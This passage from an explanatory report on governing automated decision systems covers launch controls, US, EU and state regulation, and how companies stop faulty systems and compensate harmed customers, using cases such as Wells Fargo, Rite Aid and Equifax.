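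Missed fraud takes longer to measure, because many customers notice it only when a statement arrives. The company should wait for customers' fraud reports before it expands further. It should also keep counting errors at every stage, since a fault that occurs for one customer in 100,000 would affect only about five people in the trial.

### Later changes, suppliers and stop conditions

Most systems change many times after launch. Change control means recording each change, who approved it, which tests it passed and how to reverse it. It should cover anything that can alter an outcome, including thresholds, data feeds, notices and a chatbot's instructions. In the first card-company example, replacing the original threshold with the low one quadrupled the number of wrong blocks, although nobody changed the model.

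The security company CrowdStrike released its main software in stages, but not the smaller configuration files that specified what the software should look for. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes and later began releasing these files in stages too. A company takes the same risk if it exempts "minor" changes from its checks, or if its committee approves 40 changes a week after reading only their titles.

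A company that buys its model depends on the contract for some of these controls. The contract should require notice of changes, time to test a new version while the old one still runs, and the data behind each decision. It should also require prompt reports of errors found at other clients and help in moving to another supplier. The Federal Reserve expects banks to examine and monitor purchased models even when the supplier keeps the code secret.

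A right to inspect the supplier helps only if the company uses it, and compensation clauses can make a company think it is better protected than it is. A supplier that charges $100,000 a month might refund 10% of its fee, or $10,000, after a bad month. The faulty update that doubled the card company's wrong blocks would cost the company about $500,000, even at only $10 per wrong block.

Finally, the company needs written conditions for stopping the system. Each one should set a numerical limit, name the person who acts when it is breached and specify what replaces the system. "Halt if performance deteriorates materially" is too vague to act on. Managers should agree on the limit before launch and not raise it after every breach, since people who have spent a year on a project can usually find a reason to continue.

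### US bank guidance since April 2026

From 2011, US banks based their model controls on SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. Under the new guidance, banks should still keep an inventory of their models, assign clear responsibilities, and validate and monitor the models. They should also consider what could make several models fail together, such as shared data.

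The revision is looser in other respects. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The 2011 text called for banks to review each model at least once a year, but they can now vary the frequency. The revision is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank must work out its own controls for a chatbot that can change accounts, whereas it can follow 15 years of established practice for its older credit models. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

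### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and applies to any industry. Its four parts are "govern" (policies and responsibilities), "map" (the system's purpose and the people it affects), "measure" (testing), and "manage" (what the company does about the risks). NIST added a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The framework is useful as a list of questions, but it sets no acceptable error rate, so two companies can follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

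ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles, assessments and internal audits that a company should maintain. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard. The certificate covers how the company manages its AI and does not guarantee that a particular model is accurate. The card company could be certified and still overwhelm its disputes team. A customer choosing a bank, or a bank choosing a supplier, should also ask for error rates.

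### The EU AI Act's duties on deployers

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest rules on "high-risk" systems. Among decisions about customers, these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. Three articles matter most to a company that uses one:

- Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it.
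- Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained staff with the authority to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell customers that the system helps decide their cases.
- Article 27 requires some deployers, including those that use these credit and insurance systems, to assess the effect on people's rights before first use. The assessment must cover who could suffer harm, how staff will oversee the system and how customers can complain.

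Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. The act sets no numerical threshold for this risk, so the company has to choose its own. Article 14 calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the experiments on doctors suggest that awareness alone does not prevent it.

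These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025). The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The new date for credit and insurance systems is 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products, and explains that companies were meant to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties began.

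### California and Colorado from January 2027

California and Colorado will start applying rules on automated decisions on 1 January 2027. California's regulations have been in force since January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, but businesses have another year to comply with the part on automated decisions. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act of 2024, which had never taken effect, with a narrower statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

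The states differ most in how much a person has to do before the rules stop applying. California's rules cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A decision falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Someone who approves outputs in batches without reading them would not meet that test. Colorado's law applies even when a person decides, if the software's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome.

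California requires a notice before the company uses the system, and an explanation afterwards if the customer asks for one. The company must also offer customers either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. If it offers the opt-out, it must provide at least two ways to use it, according to National Law Review. It must also keep another way of making decisions for customers who opt out, which could serve as a fallback, whereas a company that offers the appeal instead can let that alternative lapse.

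In Colorado, a company that refuses a customer has 30 days to describe, in plain language, the decision and the software's part in it. The customer can have wrong data corrected, but not a score or prediction. She can also ask for a human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, consider the underlying evidence and not simply default to the software's output. Suppliers must tell the companies that use their software about known limitations and significant updates, and companies must keep records for three years.

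Enforcement may be light. Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, and the office must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before acting. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

Exemptions keep many of the best-known failures outside all three sets of rules. The EU's credit category excludes fraud detection, and Colorado exempts fraud prevention. Colorado's law covers insurance decisions but exempts health insurers from these duties. California's privacy law exempts most data covered by federal financial or medical privacy laws. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers some data that California's does not.

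| Decision | EU AI Act's high-risk rules | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank refuses a loan | Covered | Mostly exempt | Covered |
| Card company blocks a payment as suspected fraud | Exempt | Mostly exempt | Exempt |
| Health insurer denies a claim | Not listed | Mostly exempt | Exempt |
| Rental company bills for a dent | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Colorado's law would let the loan applicant with the repaid car loan correct the record and ask for a review, but its rules would not help the woman at the garage.

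The details of Colorado's AI law were still changing late in 2026. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the Attorney General had to adopt rules before 1 January 2027 and held a public hearing on a revised draft on 26 October. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the date it would take effect.

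### Evidence that controls reduce harm

Controlled trials have the best supporting measurements. In *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (2009), Ron Kohavi and colleagues reported that only about a third of the ideas the company tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, though the staff who proposed the rest had expected them to work too. This is strong evidence that companies should test changes against a comparison group, although Microsoft measured business results, not harm to customers.

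Evidence on approvals is less favourable. For *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim surveyed people who build and run software. Teams that needed approval from a manager or committee outside the team released changes more slowly than other teams, and their changes failed just as often. The data are self-reported, and companies may require more approvals for riskier software. The book recommends review by a colleague together with automated tests.

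Surgical safety checklists have been studied both where people adopted them with care and where an authority imposed them. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Ontario later told its hospitals to adopt such checklists. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 Ontario hospitals and found no significant change in the death rate, which was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in almost all operations. Neither study was a randomised trial, and Ontario's death rate was already low, but high reported compliance there did not guarantee a benefit.

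Rules about algorithms can fail even earlier, when companies decide whether the rules apply to them. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Outsiders could not tell whether the others had broken the law or had not used a covered tool, because each employer decides whether its tool counts. Colorado's law similarly leaves companies to judge whether their software "materially influences" a decision.

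Support for the broader frameworks is mostly expert opinion. The Federal Reserve attributes its revision to supervisory experience and industry feedback, and gives no figures for the errors the old guidance prevented. NIST and ISO developed their documents by consulting specialists. The frameworks' advice is sensible and draws on real failures, but expert opinion and past failures are weaker evidence than a measured fall in wrong decisions would be.

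### The cost of delay

Business groups argue that compliance can hold back systems that would help customers. Concern about overregulation led Colorado to replace its first AI law, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new law drops mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) still objected that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they applied, and that the state had not published a cost estimate. He asked for at least 12 months between the rules' publication and their application or, failing that, a grace period or staged dates. Consumer groups led by EPIC, a privacy organisation,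 wanted stronger rules.

The complaint about timing is reasonable, because a company can't design a notice before it knows what the notice must contain. The Attorney General had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that such a promise does not bind later decisions.

Regulation can reduce the supply of new products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the EU's privacy law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave, and that the number of new apps then fell by half. Large banks and insurers can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than app developers, and some of the lost apps may have misused people's data.

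Internal controls cause delay too. If the card company's new model works and its notice is fixed, a six-month approval process means that about 60,000 people are wrongly blocked who otherwise would not have been. At $50 each, that is $3 million.

The 5% trial leaves the other 95% of customers on the old model, which causes about 9,500 avoidable wrong blocks a month. If the company instead launched to everyone at once, and the new model doubled the old wrong-block rate without anyone noticing for a month, that would cause 49,900 additional wrong blocks. The trial's daily limit would halt the same faulty model after about 80. A month-long trial therefore reduces the expected number of wrong blocks only if the chance of such a fault is above about 16%, and a one-week trial only if it is above about 4%.

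If the company's alarms would halt a full launch just as quickly, the trial adds much less protection against sudden faults. It is then mainly useful for finding slower problems, such as the longer phone calls, which a week of calls is enough to reveal. The company could therefore run the trial at 5% for a week, move to 20% if the results hold, and wait there for the fraud reports.

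## Stopping a faulty system and repairing the harm

If the card company's faulty update gets past every check, it wrongly blocks about 1,660 additional customers a day until somebody stops it. Stopping it doesn't help the customers it has already blocked. Some have missed a rent payment, and many have a fraud marker on their files that will count against them next time. The company still has to find these people, reverse the decisions, correct the records and pay for the losses.

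### Who may switch the system off

If only a committee can act on the stop conditions set at launch, a system that fails at 2 a.m. on a Saturday keeps running until the committee meets. By 10 a.m. on Monday, the update would have wrongly blocked nearly 3,900 more people. The employee on duty should therefore be able to stop a system without asking anyone, but restarting it should require its owner's approval.

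That employee also needs to know what to replace the faulty system with. The table compares three choices over a month, assuming each wrong block costs $50 and each missed fraud costs $500. The fallback is a set of crude rules that catch half of the fraud and wrongly block 0.2% of honest customers.

| Choice | Wrong blocks | Frauds missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the faulty update running | 99,800 | 2,000 | $6.0 million |
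| Restore the previous version | 49,900 | 2,000 | $3.5 million |
| Switch to crude rules | 19,960 | 10,000 | $6.0 million |

Replacing a faulty system with crude rules costs as much as the fault, so the company should restore the system's previous version if it can. It needs the rules when the previous version would fail too, for example because a data feed is corrupted.

The company can also keep the model but respond less severely to the cases it flags. Until October 2016, Wells Fargo typically froze all of a customer's accounts when it suspected a fraudulent deposit, largely because of an automated detection system. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022), this cut off more than a million customers from their money for at least two weeks on average. The bank later began holding only the suspicious deposit where that was enough to prevent fraud.

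A company that buys its model from a supplier needs its own way to turn it off, such as a setting that makes its payment software ignore the model's score. Otherwise, the company has to wait for the supplier to respond.

### Wells Fargo's mortgage error

Wells Fargo took more than four years to fix another fault after noticing it. The bank used software to assess which struggling mortgage borrowers qualified for a loan modification, a change in terms that can let them keep their homes. From at least 2011, the software's formulas overstated the lawyers' fees for a foreclosure, so some borrowers who qualified appeared not to. Because the bank didn't charge them the inflated fees, they had no wrong bill to question.

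According to the CFPB, the bank noticed the problem in late 2013 but concluded that the error had not stopped anyone from getting a modification. It tried to correct the fees anyway. In March 2018 it found that the correction had not worked and that it was still failing to offer some borrowers modifications. The surest way to test a conclusion like the one in 2013 is to rerun every past refusal with the right fee and count how many become approvals.

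The bank's first public count was also too low. *Wells Fargo Faces Tax Credit Probes, New Problems with Mortgage Borrowers* (LaCapra and Schroeder, 2018) reported that about 625 borrowers should have qualified, that 400 of them had lost their homes to foreclosure, and that the bank had set aside $8 million. Later that year, an expanded review raised the bank's figures to about 870 borrowers and 545 foreclosures. By December 2022 the bank was paying about $77.2 million to some 3,200 accounts with wrong outcomes, or roughly $24,000 each, though those accounts may cover a wider group than the earlier counts. Wells Fargo agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying its findings.

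The faulty system was conventional software, not AI, which should have made the repair easier because a bank can correct a fixed formula and rerun old applications. That is harder with a machine-learning model the bank has since retrained, and harder still with a chatbot that words each answer differently. But as with an AI fault, the error could affect any application the formula assessed, and borrowers couldn't see the incorrect number.

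### Finding customers who never complained

Suppose the card company's faulty update runs for a month, half of the 49,900 additional customers phone, and staff fix 80% of their cases. The company has then helped 19,960 people and left 29,940 with an uncorrected mistake. The card customers at least know that something happened, while the Wells Fargo borrowers had no reason to suspect a wrong fee.

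Small losses can also go unnoticed for years. TSB, a New Zealand bank, reworded its terms for business accounts in 2017, but for six years its systems kept charging 25 cents for some transactions that the new terms no longer listed. News Wire's *TSB overcharged business accounts for six years, FMA warns* (2026) quotes a regulator who said customers had "no practical way to check these fees for themselves". TSB repaid NZ$1.73 million across 7,309 accounts, an average of about NZ$237.

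A company can use its own records to find customers harmed by a fault. It uses its log of changes to establish when the fault began and ended, then reruns every decision from that period with a corrected version of the system and lists the ones that come out differently. The faulty card update blocked 117,800 people in a month, of whom the previous version would have blocked 67,900. The company can clear the other 49,900 without waiting for them to call. The search misses people whom the previous version would also have wrongly blocked.

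The company should check carefully when the error began and ended. Wells Fargo first believed its fee error had ended in October 2015, but later found related errors that lasted until April 2018.

Some banks still leave customers to seek their own refunds after a system failure. On 16 November 2026 a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments, including some at other banks, and on 2 December Wells Fargo customers could not log in. *'It is not cyber-related'* (Amure, 2026) reports that neither bank had announced automatic refunds of the resulting fees. US guidance tells customers to ask for a refund but doesn't require banks to agree. Chase charges $34 per overdraft, up to three times a business day. It could search for accounts that were overdrawn while an incoming payment was late, though it would be hard to link every fee to the outage.

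### Rite Aid's facial recognition

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, could not have traced everyone it had wrongly accused, because its staff often didn't record what happened. Software compared shoppers' faces on camera with a database of pictures of tens of thousands of people the company suspected of theft or other misconduct. When the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones. Most entries in the database included an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

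The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) alleged in a complaint against the company that the system produced thousands of false matches. One picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, they called the police and asked a Black woman to leave, although they described the person in the stored picture as "a white lady with blonde hair".

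The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or measured false matches during its pilot. The software calculated a confidence score for each match, but employees generally didn't see it. Their training said little or nothing about false matches. Employees also failed to record an outcome for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020, so Rite Aid could not calculate the system's error rate.

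Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned it from using facial recognition in its shops and online for five years. The company had 45 days to delete the pictures and any models built from them, and 60 days to tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

The order also restricts any other system Rite Aid might use to monitor customers' faces, voices or bodies for security. The company must notify people when it adds them to a watchlist or takes harmful action against them, unless safety prevents it. It must acknowledge a complaint within seven days and answer it within another 30. Each month it must remove pictures that have caused two or more wrong matches. It must stop using a system if the company lacks reliable scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate.

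These terms would have prevented much of the harm, and FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya called the order "a baseline" for other companies, The Record reported. But the notice rules apply to future systems, so they did not help shoppers whom employees had already thrown out. Deleting the pictures also removed evidence that could have helped identify those shoppers. A company in this position should look for the people it harmed before it deletes anything, though Rite Aid probably had no names for most of them.

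### What to record for each decision

A company can't recreate these records after a fault appears. It has to save them when it makes the decision.

| Record | What it lets the company do later |
|---|---|
| Model version | Identify which customers a faulty version affected |
| Inputs as they were that day | Rerun the decision, and tell wrong data from a wrong model |
| Score, threshold and action | Find people whom a corrected threshold would have approved |
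| Notice sent, with its date | Correct what the customer was told and reopen missed deadlines |
| Reviewer, evidence seen and answer | Recheck other cases that the same person approved |
| Everyone who received the result | Correct copies at other companies |

For a chatbot, the company should also save the conversation, the policy passages the software retrieved and each change to the account.

Storing decision records for years costs little. At two kilobytes each, ten million records a month add up to 1.2 terabytes over five years, which fits on one ordinary disk. Logs kept for only six months, the minimum under the EU AI Act, would have covered less than a tenth of the time Wells Fargo's error lasted. Privacy is a better reason than cost to limit how long records are kept, especially records of faces, which the Rite Aid order generally allows the company to keep for no more than five years.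 A company can keep most decision records longer if only staff who investigate faults can open them.

### Correcting copies at other companies

Reversing a decision doesn't correct the copies a company has already sent out. In March 2022 Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, put "test code" on a live server that calculated credit scores, according to the CFPB. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, says the fault gave hundreds of thousands of people inaccurate scores. In New York alone, it lowered the scores of more than 76,000 people over three weeks, Newsday reported, and some lenders and insurers charged them more as a result.

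Equifax could correct the scores, but only lenders could change the loans they had priced using the wrong ones, so Equifax had to tell each lender which scores were wrong. News10NBC's *New York AG settles with Equifax over credit score errors* reports that Equifax fixed the fault within weeks and then told the lenders, who compensated customers. The company's settlement with New York also required it to update its change-control policies, according to Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025).

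A corrected record can also become wrong again. In its order against Equifax, the CFPB (2025) describes errors that returned to customers' files after the customers had successfully disputed them. Equifax normally hid a deleted debt and blocked it from reappearing, but the block worked only if the new entry matched the old one almost exactly. If a lender sold the debt to a collection agency, the agency's entry could get through. Some lenders also sent files that overwrote corrections, and Equifax sometimes erased a debt completely, leaving nothing to compare with a new entry.

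The lender with the false $6,000 car loan should therefore correct its own database before it contacts the bureau, or the next file it sends may restore the mistake. After sending that file, it should check the bureau's copy again. It should also report the mistake to any company that has bought the debt.

### Setting the compensation

Money the company wrongly took, plus interest, is the easiest part of the compensation to calculate. TSB also paid customers for the time they had been without their money. Losses that resulted from the decision, such as a late fee or a more expensive loan, differ for each customer and are harder to prove.

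A flat payment avoids that problem but gives people the same amount even when their losses differ. The CFPB required Wells Fargo to pay at least $150 to each customer or group of joint owners with a frozen account. For a two-week freeze, that is about $11 a day. This may be generous for someone with a second account but far too little for someone who lost an apartment. For a wrongly repossessed car, the bank had to pay $4,000 for transport and other expenses, plus repossession costs. If it had sold the car for less than its market value, it also had to pay the difference.

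Companies can sensibly send everyone affected a flat amount automatically and let people with larger losses claim more. The flat payment should not depend on a form, because only about 12% of customers responded even to clearer letters in the British trial on redress. Customers also should not have to give up the right to sue in order to be paid, a condition the CFPB forbade Wells Fargo from imposing.

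Someone independent should check the calculation, because the repair can also be faulty. In a separate case, the Department of Justice reports, a review found that Wells Fargo had calculated some refunds with a formula that underpaid people. Correcting the formula added $658,344 to the refunds. The review also identified about $1.7 million in refunds for practices that occurred before the servicing of some accounts was transferred.

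### When supplier and deployer blame each other

In its contract, Rite Aid's first supplier disclaimed responsibility for misidentification. Some alerts also carried a warning that if the information was wrong, "you assume the cost of any correction". The FTC brought its case against Rite Aid, which had chosen to act on the alerts. Air Canada could not avoid liability to Jake Moffatt by blaming its chatbot. Customers have no contract with the supplier and often don't know its name, so the company using the system should pay them first and then recover the money from the supplier.

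Regulators have made companies see that customers are refunded before recovering the money from others. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required Wells Fargo to ensure that borrowers got refunds of certain fees that car dealers had collected, but left the bank free to seek reimbursement from others. The bank could not pass on its $1.7 billion penalty, even to an insurer.

How much the supplier should repay depends on who could have prevented the harm. Suppliers reasonably object to unlimited liability because they don't control how a deployer uses their product. Rite Aid's first supplier had told it that poor photographs were useless for matching faces, yet employees kept adding them to the database. Deployers can reply that they often can't inspect the model. When the supplier is plainly at fault, it may pay, as Equifax did when it covered the compensation lenders paid their customers.

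Many faults involve both companies. Suppose a supplier sent the card company a faulty update, and a daily count of blocks would have exposed the fault within a day. The additional wrong blocks made on the first day cost customers and the card company about $83,000, and those made over a month cost $2.5 million. One fair contract would make the supplier pay for the first day and the card company pay for the other $2.4 million, which it could have prevented by counting blocks daily. If the supplier had known about the fault and said nothing, it should pay for the whole month. To settle such a dispute, both companies need their own logs of when the version changed, when the first warning appeared and who received it.
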